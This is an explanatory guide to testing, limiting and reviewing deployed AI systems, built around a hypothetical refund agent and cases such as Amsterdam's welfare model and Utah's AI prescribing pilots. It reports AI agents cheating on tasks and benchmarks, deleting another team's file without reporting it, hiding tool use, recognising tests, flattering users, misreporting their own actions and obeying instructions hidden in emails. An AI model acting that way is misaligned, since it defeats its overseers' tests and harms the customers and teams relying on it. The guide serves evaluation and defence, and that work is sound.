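A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a test should run each case several times. An agent that handles a refund correctly in 90% of runs will get it right five times in a row only 59% of the time. Repeated runs don't replace more cases, though, because ten runs of 30 cases cover much less of the variety in customers' requests than 300 different cases do.

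Testers should give agents realistic tasks in a copy of the live system, with real tools and fake money. They should check what changed in the records, because the agent's own account may leave out the damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

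In adversarial testing, people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The energy supplier's refund agent reads customers' emails, so testers should hide instructions in some of them, such as an order to approve a £200 refund. One failed attack is weak evidence that the agent is safe, since an attacker can keep trying. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded. At that rate, an attacker with 15 independent tries would succeed at least once about 35% of the time. Success rates also vary by model. The chance that at least one of 15 different hidden-instruction attacks would succeed was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

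Reading thousands of results is slow, so many testers have another language model grade them. These graders can miss what the tester is looking for. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which Meta's researchers asked models to find cheating in 169 logs of AI agents doing research. A typical log had more than a million characters, and usually only one command was a cheat. The best grader, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Newer models may do better, but an organisation should still check its grader against human judgements on a random sample.

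Cheating is also easier to detect when testers plant the shortcut themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) put known shortcuts into programming tasks so that software could detect when an agent used one. The energy supplier could do the same by leaving a manager's approval code where its refund agent can access it, forbidding the agent to use it, and recording any attempt. This would give a reliable count of attempts to use that shortcut, but it would miss shortcuts nobody had thought of.

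Some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would evaluate its "ability". Astra used a chess program in all 20 runs and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five runs. Five runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance. A tester should therefore write out the rules in full and still check whether the agent reports what it did.

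A model may also recognise a test from clues such as invented names, round numbers and empty account histories, and behave better than it would in real use. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game developers' alignment benchmarks. An organisation can reduce both problems by using its own private cases, including real ones where privacy law allows, and comparing the results with live logs. If the refund agent overpays nobody in 1,000 test cases but overpays 12 customers in the next 1,000 live ones, the test is missing something important.

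### Gray Swan's cheating rates

A buyer can use public tests to decide which models are worth testing locally. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. Each model's cheating rate is its average across the scenarios.

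| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the estimates are imprecise. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The test can distinguish a model that cheats 4% of the time from one that cheats 60% of the time, but small differences between the top-ranked models mean little. The developer is a poor guide to how often a model cheats, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

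Gray Swan has a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. Chowdhry reports in *Gray Swan Raises $40 Million Series A To Scale AI Security Platform* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use its security platform. PulseAugur reports in *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI's models took the top four places in the ranking. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It publishes the results for each model and environment, so outsiders can check its arithmetic. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the tests hard for outsiders to repeat.

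AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisation leaders, says that evaluators working inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. The same reasoning applies to public rankings like Gray Swan's, though the letter doesn't cover them. This makes a second source valuable, even though it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

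The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does not depend on such customers, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates from 475 runs per model, including 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude 4.7 Opus. Because these tests used older models and cybersecurity tasks, they can't confirm Gray Swan's ranking, but they support its broader finding that cheating is common enough for a buyer to test for it.

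### How audits go wrong

An audit can fail because there is too little to examine. The September 2026 audit found no testing documents for four of five AI uses at the US tax agency. Bracken reports that the responsible managers "did not prioritize documenting or standardizing" their data checks, while acknowledging that better records would probably improve decisions about risk. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and missing documents don't prove that nobody did the tests. But without a record of the data, method and pass mark, nobody can repeat a test after the model changes. The agency agreed to adopt standard procedures and said it had already done so.

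New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a legal requirement for audits can have little effect. Employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws to mandate an independent bias audit of algorithmic systems. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools.

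The city's enforcement did little to resolve this. The state comptroller called it "ineffective" in an audit published in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An employer that published nothing was therefore less likely to attract attention than one that published a flawed audit. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

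Better enforcement wouldn't fix the design of the audits. They report selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach and doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks good workers. Under certain conditions, employers can also rely on an audit that uses other employers' applicants, which creates the same problem that hospitals had with Epic's figures. An employer that wants a useful audit should have the auditor sample the employer's own applicants, and should decide in advance what result would make it stop using the tool.

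## Limiting what a running system can do

Suppose tests show that the energy supplier's refund agent sometimes obeys instructions hidden in customers' emails. The supplier can't retrain the model, which belongs to an AI developer, but it can limit what the agent can do. The agent currently uses a database login that an engineer copied from their own account during the trial. The agent can read every customer's record, change bank details, delete entries and pay refunds of up to £200 each.

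### Removing functions and narrowing access

The strongest control is to remove functions that could do serious harm. The agent doesn't need to delete records or change bank details to pay a refund, so the supplier should remove both abilities. After that, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can make the agent misuse them. That work then goes back to staff. If 30 customers a day want to change their bank details and each change takes a clerk four minutes, this adds two hours of work a day.

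Removing an ability from an agent fails if the agent can get the same result another way. For example, an agent that loses its delete tool can still delete records if it has a general tool for running database commands. Telling the agent never to delete records doesn't remove the ability, because the agent could ignore the instruction. An engineer can check whether the ability is gone by logging in as the agent and trying to delete a test record.

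Nolla Health, a start-up, has used AI to prescribe acne treatments in a state-approved Utah pilot since October 2026. The AI handles only treatments that patients put on their skin, and the company's clinicians handle any other medication, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Patients with severe or complex acne also go to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. The referral is probably the weaker safeguard, since it works only if someone or something recognises that a case is severe.

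The supplier can still narrow the functions that the agent needs. The agent should have its own login, with permission to read payments and tariffs but not, for example, the medical-equipment register. The database should show it only the record of the customer it is dealing with. The software should take the customer's number from their verified login, because if the agent fills in the number, somebody may get it to open another customer's record.

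Limits on total spending matter as much as limits on single payments. An agent that can pay £200 ten times a minute could lose £120,000 in an hour. A cap of £10,000 a day would stop it after five minutes.

Narrow access blocks some legitimate work, such as a refund to the executor of a customer who has died. After a storm, the agent may also reach its daily cap by noon. Staff then ask for wider access, someone grants it, and nobody removes it later. An expiry date on every added permission prevents these permissions from accumulating. Two permissions that look harmless alone can also be dangerous together. An agent that may read private records and email any address can leak the records without exceeding either permission, so the supplier should let it write only to the address on the customer's account.

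### Confirmations, filters and warnings

A refund is hard to recover once the money has left the bank, so the payment software can hold it until a member of staff confirms the payee and the amount. This prevents a wrong payment if the person notices the error, but it takes up staff time and makes customers wait. If only refunds above £50 require confirmation, the agent might pay £150 as three refunds of £50, so the threshold should apply to each customer's total for the month.

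Making an action reversible often takes less work than having someone confirm it. For example, a database can keep deleted entries for 30 days, and payment software can delay all refunds by an hour so that staff can cancel a bad batch.

Filters check what goes into the model or what comes out. Suppose the agent receives 10,000 emails a month, 50 of which contain hidden instructions. A filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly holds back 1% of the rest would stop 45 attacks and let five through, and staff would have to release about 100 genuine emails. An attacker can also reword the instruction, translate it or put it in an image to try to get past the filter.

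Filters are more dependable when they compare the output with a known fact. If the supplier's refund window is 60 days, software can block any reply that gives a different number. That would catch a reply that gives the outdated 90-day deadline, but not one that gives it as "about three months".

Warnings are the weakest control. A line under the chat window saying that answers may be wrong costs almost nothing, but customers who read it still don't know which answers are wrong. Even a link to the correct policy didn't help the passenger in *Moffatt*. Organisations also shouldn't expect a warning to protect them from liability. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

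### Versions, rollback and a fallback

A control that works with one model may fail with the next. Version pinning means naming a specific, dated version of the model in the software, so that the provider's newest release doesn't replace it automatically. The supplier should also record which instructions, tools, filters and documents it used with that version. Otherwise it can't tell which setup a test result applies to.

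Pinning a model version prevents surprise changes, but the supplier also misses improvements, including better resistance to hidden instructions. Pinning also works only until the provider retires that version. According to Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

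In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. If customers ask 2,000 refund questions a month, a 5% share asks about 100 of them. If the new version gets one answer in five wrong, the fault affects about 20 customers in the first month instead of 400. Small faults are harder to detect, because a version that fails in 2% of cases has a 13% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. The supplier can get more evidence, at no risk to customers, by running the new version on all 2,000 questions without showing customers its answers.

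If the release goes badly, the supplier can roll back to the old version, but undoing what the new version did is harder. LeadDev's *AI governance is now an engineering problem* (2026), a practitioner's account of unnamed companies, describes an agent that was updating software in several steps. It had changed a configuration and partly run another process when the third step failed. By then, a different service had started using the new configuration. Reversing the first two steps took four hours and brought that service down, because nobody had planned how to undo them.

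The refund agent needs such a plan too. If a log keeps the old value of every record the agent changes, staff can undo the changes from one faulty run. Restoring last night's backup instead would also erase everything customers and staff had entered since.

The supplier also needs a fallback for doing the work while the agent is off. Processing the agent's 120 daily refunds by hand takes 20 hours, so the supplier needs four people working six hours a day. If only two still know the procedure, the backlog grows by 48 refunds a day. Switching the agent off for an afternoon every few months would reveal this shortage before an emergency. A second AI model can cover an outage at the first provider, but it won't help if the fault is in the tariff documents that both models read.

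### Loosening controls in stages

Organisations can start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates. Nolla's pilot does this in three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Physicians' role | Minimum length | Likely upper limit on the error rate after an error-free stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks | 3% |
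| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks | 0.6% |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not applicable | Depends on the number of patients |

The last column uses the 3/*n* rule, which gives the upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence when *n* random cases contain no errors. KSL describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients, which would bring the total to about 600 and the limit to about 0.5%.

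A system that is wrong one time in ten would almost never get through 100 patients without a mistake, so an error-free first stage would rule it out. But an error that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 100. The rule also assumes that later patients resemble the first 100, who may be younger or more comfortable with phones.

To move to the pilot's next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. Many disagreements may be harmless, since two doctors can reasonably choose different creams. Two physicians check each case independently, so Nolla can measure how often they disagree with each other, which is a much better benchmark than a fixed 95%.

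The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage shows how safe the AI is when two physicians check its prescriptions. If the AI proposed a dangerous prescription and a physician rejected it, no patient would be hurt. The result is therefore weaker evidence about the later stages, which depend on the AI being safe without those checks. The state should give more weight to which prescriptions physicians rejected and why.

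Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That is enough to reveal quite rare errors if the cases resembled real patients, but we can't judge how well the system did without knowing how many errors it made.

Monthly sampling will also miss rare faults. If the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong, a 10% sample has a 59% chance of missing all five. Physicians must also check every side effect and escalation, which partly makes up for this, but those checks won't catch a patient who simply gets no better and stops using the app.

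Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, caused more controversy. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If the first 250 had no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 1.2%. In April the Utah Medical Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately, objecting that every refill requires a clinical reassessment and that the state had not consulted the board. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but the objection applies mainly to the later ones. KSL reports that the state involved members of its medical licensing board in planning the acne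 pilot.

An organisation that copies this approach should also decide in advance when it would move the system back a stage. The energy supplier might again require staff to approve every refund if a monthly sample contains two overpayments. Without such a rule, managers who have moved those staff to other work will be reluctant to bring them back.

### Human approval

People who approve an AI system's output often miss its mistakes. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Another is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention after many routine requests.

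In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is more anecdotal. LeadDev describes an engineer who approved an AI tool's suggestion during an outage. When another service began to fail three days later, the engineer could only remember approving "something about timeouts". At a start-up, staff had approved a faulty software change, but afterwards nobody could say who had understood it. These stories can't show how common the problem is, but they illustrate why a record of approval is poor evidence that somebody checked.

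Approval also takes a lot of work. Suppose an insurer's AI system makes 2,000 decisions a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one. That is 100 hours of checking a day, or about 17 people working six hours each, not counting leave. If the insurer assigns only five people, it can still say that a human approves every decision, but they will have only 54 seconds for each one.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because cuts had left the government without the resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let agents work without a person only if the agents had minimal privileges and ran on a well-analysed network with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection disagreed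 at the same event, comparing AI to a gun in a child's hands, with the adult still responsible for the consequences.

Rojas is right that approval is a weak control without enough staff, and tight permissions are a better use of limited money. But a staff shortage doesn't make a harmful action safer. If an agency can't afford to check decisions that could take away someone's benefits, it should stop the system from making them. For high-impact uses, the White House memorandum requires human oversight as a minimum practice, so an agency would need a waiver to drop it.

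The insurer can reduce the workload by choosing which decisions people check. Suppose it sends them the 100 decisions with the most serious consequences, at ten minutes each, and a random 100 of the rest, at three minutes each. That takes just under 22 hours, or four people. Most decisions then go through unchecked, so this works only if the insurer can recognise the serious ones and reverse the others. The random sample shows whether the insurer is sorting decisions correctly.

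The people who approve decisions need to see the original evidence. If they read only the AI's summary of a claim, they will probably miss anything the summary leaves out. Rejecting a decision should take no more effort than approving it, and rejections shouldn't count against anyone's speed target. It also helps to have staff record their own decision on some cases before they see the AI's.

The insurer should measure how often staff override the system, and plant known errors to find out whether they override the decisions that are wrong. Suppose the system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them, or 20, are wrong. If staff catch 12 of every 20 planted errors, and real errors are as easy to spot, about eight wrong decisions a day get through. The override rate alone can't show this, even if it matches the 1% error rate, because staff might be rejecting correct decisions and approving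 wrong ones. The software must also block any planted error that staff approve, so that the test doesn't harm a real customer.

### What a buyer can control

Most organisations buy their AI systems and can't change the model, but they can choose which features to switch on, which records to connect and, if the provider offers a choice, which version to use. The energy supplier can also route all traffic between the agent and the database through software that the supplier runs, so it can cut off the agent's access without waiting for the vendor.

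The buyer depends on the contract to govern changes the provider makes. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, has a new standard clause for contracts to buy large language models and products built on them. It took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. The table draws on Zava; Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*; and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

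| Event | What the contractor must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A change makes the model less accurate or weakens its safeguards | Tell the government within seven calendar days of identifying the change | The change may already have done harm |
| A new model replaces the old one | Provide access to both for at least 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | "Reasonable efforts" only |
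| Another company retires the underlying model | Pass on the notice within five business days and provide the successor as soon as it is available | No guaranteed overlap |
| The government wants to test the system | Provide tools for automated tests of the system as staff actually use it | "Best efforts" only |
| The contractor materially violates the clause | Tell the contracting officer within 72 hours | Applies only to material violations |
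| The contract ends | Delete government data, including search indexes and fine-tuned model weights, and document the deletion | The government can direct otherwise in writing |

The notice period for harmful changes gives buyers limited protection, because the contractor may take weeks to discover a change. If a model gets worse on the 1st of the month, and the contractor discovers this on the 20th and notifies the buyer on the 27th, the refund agent will have handled about 3,100 refunds by then. Buyers therefore need their own tests even with a good contract.

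The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed any performance problems. The right is valuable because an agency doesn't have to prove a fault first, but it will be hard to use without a fallback. The clause takes precedence over the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict.

Leaving can still be expensive for an agency. If the government terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, an agency that spends $250,000 on decommissioning can recover at most $100,000.

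Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the clause a significant improvement on the drafts. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term nobody has defined. Vague terms also cause trouble in private contracts, so the energy supplier would do better to specify a maximum error rate on refund questions and the test that measures it.

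The supplier doesn't have GSA's bargaining power, but it can ask for many of the same terms when a contract comes up for renewal. Zava recommends trying out each right during the pilot, for example by running a test on the live service and asking for a sample deletion record. This is good advice, particularly because the clause is too new for anyone to know how much access "reasonable efforts" will produce.

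A 30-day overlap is useful only if the tests are ready. Suppose two people each need five minutes to write the correct answer to a refund question. For 2,000 questions, that is about 167 hours each, or more than five weeks at six working hours a day. The supplier should therefore prepare the questions and answers before the notice arrives and update them whenever its refund rules change.

A company should store its tests outside the provider's tools, along with its logs and the instructions it has written for the agent. OpenAI had scheduled its Evals service, which developers used to test models, to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic was due to retire a version of its Sonnet model. A company that relied on both would have had to rebuild its tests while choosing a replacement model.

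## Reviewing a system and deciding whether it may continue

When an AI developer retires the model behind the energy supplier's refund agent, the supplier has to decide whether the agent may run on the replacement model, and within what limits. Named people make that decision in a review, where they weigh stated evidence.

### What starts a review

| Trigger | Example | What the review should cover |
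|---|---|---|
| A date | Six months have passed since the last review | Everything, including small changes since then |
| A change to the model, tools or data | The provider replaces the model | Repeated tests and the agent's permissions |
| New users or a new purpose | The website assistant opens to business customers | Who could now suffer harm, and tests on their questions |
| An incident | The agent pays the same refund twice | The cause, and other systems that share it |

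Reviewing a system on a fixed date catches changes that seem too small to justify their own review. Over six months, staff might add eight documents to the assistant, shorten its instructions and let it read meter data, without anyone testing the combination. A high-risk system might need a review every six months and a low-risk one every two years. AuditBoard, which sells audit software, recommends continuous updates instead of annual reviews, according to Accounting Today. That is good advice for the records, but people still need to weigh all the evidence together at some point.

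If a change might count as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act, the supplier also needs legal advice before it goes ahead.

### The evidence and the people

The system's owner assembles an evidence file and sends it out a few days before the meeting. It contains the inventory entry, the changes since the last review, the risk assessment, test results on the supplier's own cases, and samples of logs, complaints and overrides. The owner should also list what is still unknown. The file should include staff objections in their original wording, because successive summaries by managers can turn a specific warning into something vague like "some concerns about tone".

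Many organisations would struggle to produce such a file. In a survey by accounting firm Grant Thornton, 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days, according to Global Legal Post's *Majority of US business leaders not confident they could pass AI audit*. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that 7% of organisations still piloting AI were very confident, compared with 74% of those that had fully integrated it. Because the survey measured confidence and not audit results, the second group may keep better records or may just be more optimistic.

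Five people are enough to review the refund agent: the head of customer support, who owns it; the engineer who ran the tests; a clerk who deals with its mistakes; a lawyer; and the head of risk, who has authority over its limits and makes the decision. The clerk may know about problems that never reached the complaints log.

### The decision and the follow-up

Suppose the new model overpaid in 4 of 1,000 past refund cases, compared with 15 for the old one. But the new model obeyed hidden instructions in 6 of 200 test emails, compared with 2 for the old one. The head of risk has four options.

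| Decision | When it is suitable | What it would mean for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The residual risk is acceptable | The new model handles all refunds up to £200 |
| Continue with conditions | The risk is acceptable if someone does specific extra work | The same, but staff check 50 random refunds a week |
| Restrict | The risk is acceptable for some uses only | The new model handles refunds up to £50 |
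| Stop | No practical limit makes the risk acceptable | Staff process every refund |

The fall in overpayments is probably real (*z* is about 2.5). Chance could explain the difference in obeyed instructions (*z* is about 1.4), but the sample is too small to rule out a real difference. The head of risk therefore limits the agent to refunds of £50 per customer per month and asks for a larger test, with 1,000 emails for each model. If the rates stay the same, *z* will be about 3.2, and the supplier will know that the new model is easier to manipulate. If 30 of the 120 daily refunds exceed £50, the limit adds five hours of staff work a day.

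The written reasons can fit on one page. They should give the decision, the deciding evidence, the best argument against the decision and the result that would change it. Here the best counterargument is that customers owed larger refunds will wait longer. The next reviewer can then see that somebody considered this and check whether the wait was worse than expected.

Each condition needs a responsible person, a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For instance, if nobody has repeated the email test by the deadline, the agent stays off until somebody does. Someone other than the owner should also ask the agent to pay a test customer £60, to check that the payment software blocks the payment.

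### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a review in which the company made the wrong decision. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

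The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

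Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified withholding the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

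The user trial was weak evidence because it tested whether people liked the model, and a model that flatters people by calling their plans brilliant will probably do well on that test. The testers' unease was vague, but the flattery was not inflating it. For each favourable result, a reviewer should ask whether the suspected fault could have produced it.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's sycophancy clearly went against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. Other organisations can look for the same gap by listing each of their rules for a system alongside the test that would detect a breach.

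By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the update for up to five days.

OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even subtle changes. More importantly, it said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had mostly concerned harm by malicious users. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include the testers' reports, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

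### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, bad results on behaviour did stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help but worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

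In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. The cancellation is therefore better evidence of a change in its process than the promise it made after the ChatGPT update.

Still, OpenAI's decision was easier than one about a system already in use, because no customer depended on GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had other reasons to be cautious after a summer of reports about misbehaving AI agents. It had already paused some training for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back a large training run until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements.

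OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before the company's own staff use it. Ordinary companies need the same safeguard for pilots with their own staff, because these can access live customer records long before customers see the product.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Investigators could demand a flagged applicant's bank statements or visit their home, but a flag didn't automatically lead to rejection. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and documents and had the city run further tests on its own records.

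The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The city had trained it on past investigations, and more than half of the applications in that data were labelled as worth investigating. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. But the results for this first model depended on the choice of measure.

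| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those not worth investigating | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. Judging by the figures, about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, and when those rates differ this much, the measures can't all be equal for both groups. However, city staff labelled which applications were worth investigating, so the difference may partly reflect bias.

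The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. In training, it gave past cases worth investigating more weight if the applicant had a Western nationality and less if the applicant had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for the other past cases. This nearly closed the gap by nationality but widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else.

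According to the entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model treated people more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and it judged applications better than staff did. The city promised to decide after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the model on all incoming applications. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations mostly rose, but the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

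The city had trained the model on data with far too many suspicious cases, so its threshold for flagging people was probably too low. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The pilot's results were also harder to interpret because the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening. If the city had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, it could have compared the two methods under the same conditions.

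People disagree about the lesson. An MIT Technology Review article, republished by the Pulitzer Center, stresses that Amsterdam followed emerging best practices and spent much time and money, but its system was still neither fair nor effective. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible to prevent completely, and that it might be better to focus on preventing fraud in the first place. Weerts finds it hard to say whether governments should give up such algorithms altogether, and mentions that Amnesty International bases its view on the Dutch government's record.

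Weerts is right that tests on past cases can't rule out discrimination in live use, as the pilot clearly shows. But one failed model is weak evidence that every such model will fail. Abandoning the model also doesn't make the screening fair, since caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men. The decision to stop was sound mainly because the promised benefits never appeared, so there was nothing to weigh against the new bias. The decision would have been much harder if the model had found many more real errors while placing a heavier burden on one group.

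The city was right to test the model first without consequences for applicants, limit the live trial to three months, say beforehand that it would decide afterwards whether to continue, and then act on the results. Before the pilot, it had been confident that the system was fair, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. Many organisations would have found it easier to adjust the threshold and carry on.

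### Systems that nobody has reviewed

Amsterdam could review its model before adopting it permanently, but many organisations have run systems for years without any review. In a poll by the accounting and consulting firm EY of 500 technology leaders in the United States, more than half of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval or oversight, according to CIO Dive.

Suppose the energy supplier has 40 such systems and two reviewers, and a full review takes ten person-days. Reviewing every system in full would take 400 person-days, or about a year for the two reviewers. The supplier could instead spend ten person-days on each of six high-risk systems, three on each of 14 medium-risk systems and half a day on each of 20 low-risk systems. That would take 112 person-days, or about 11 weeks for the two reviewers. They should begin with the systems that could do the worst harm.

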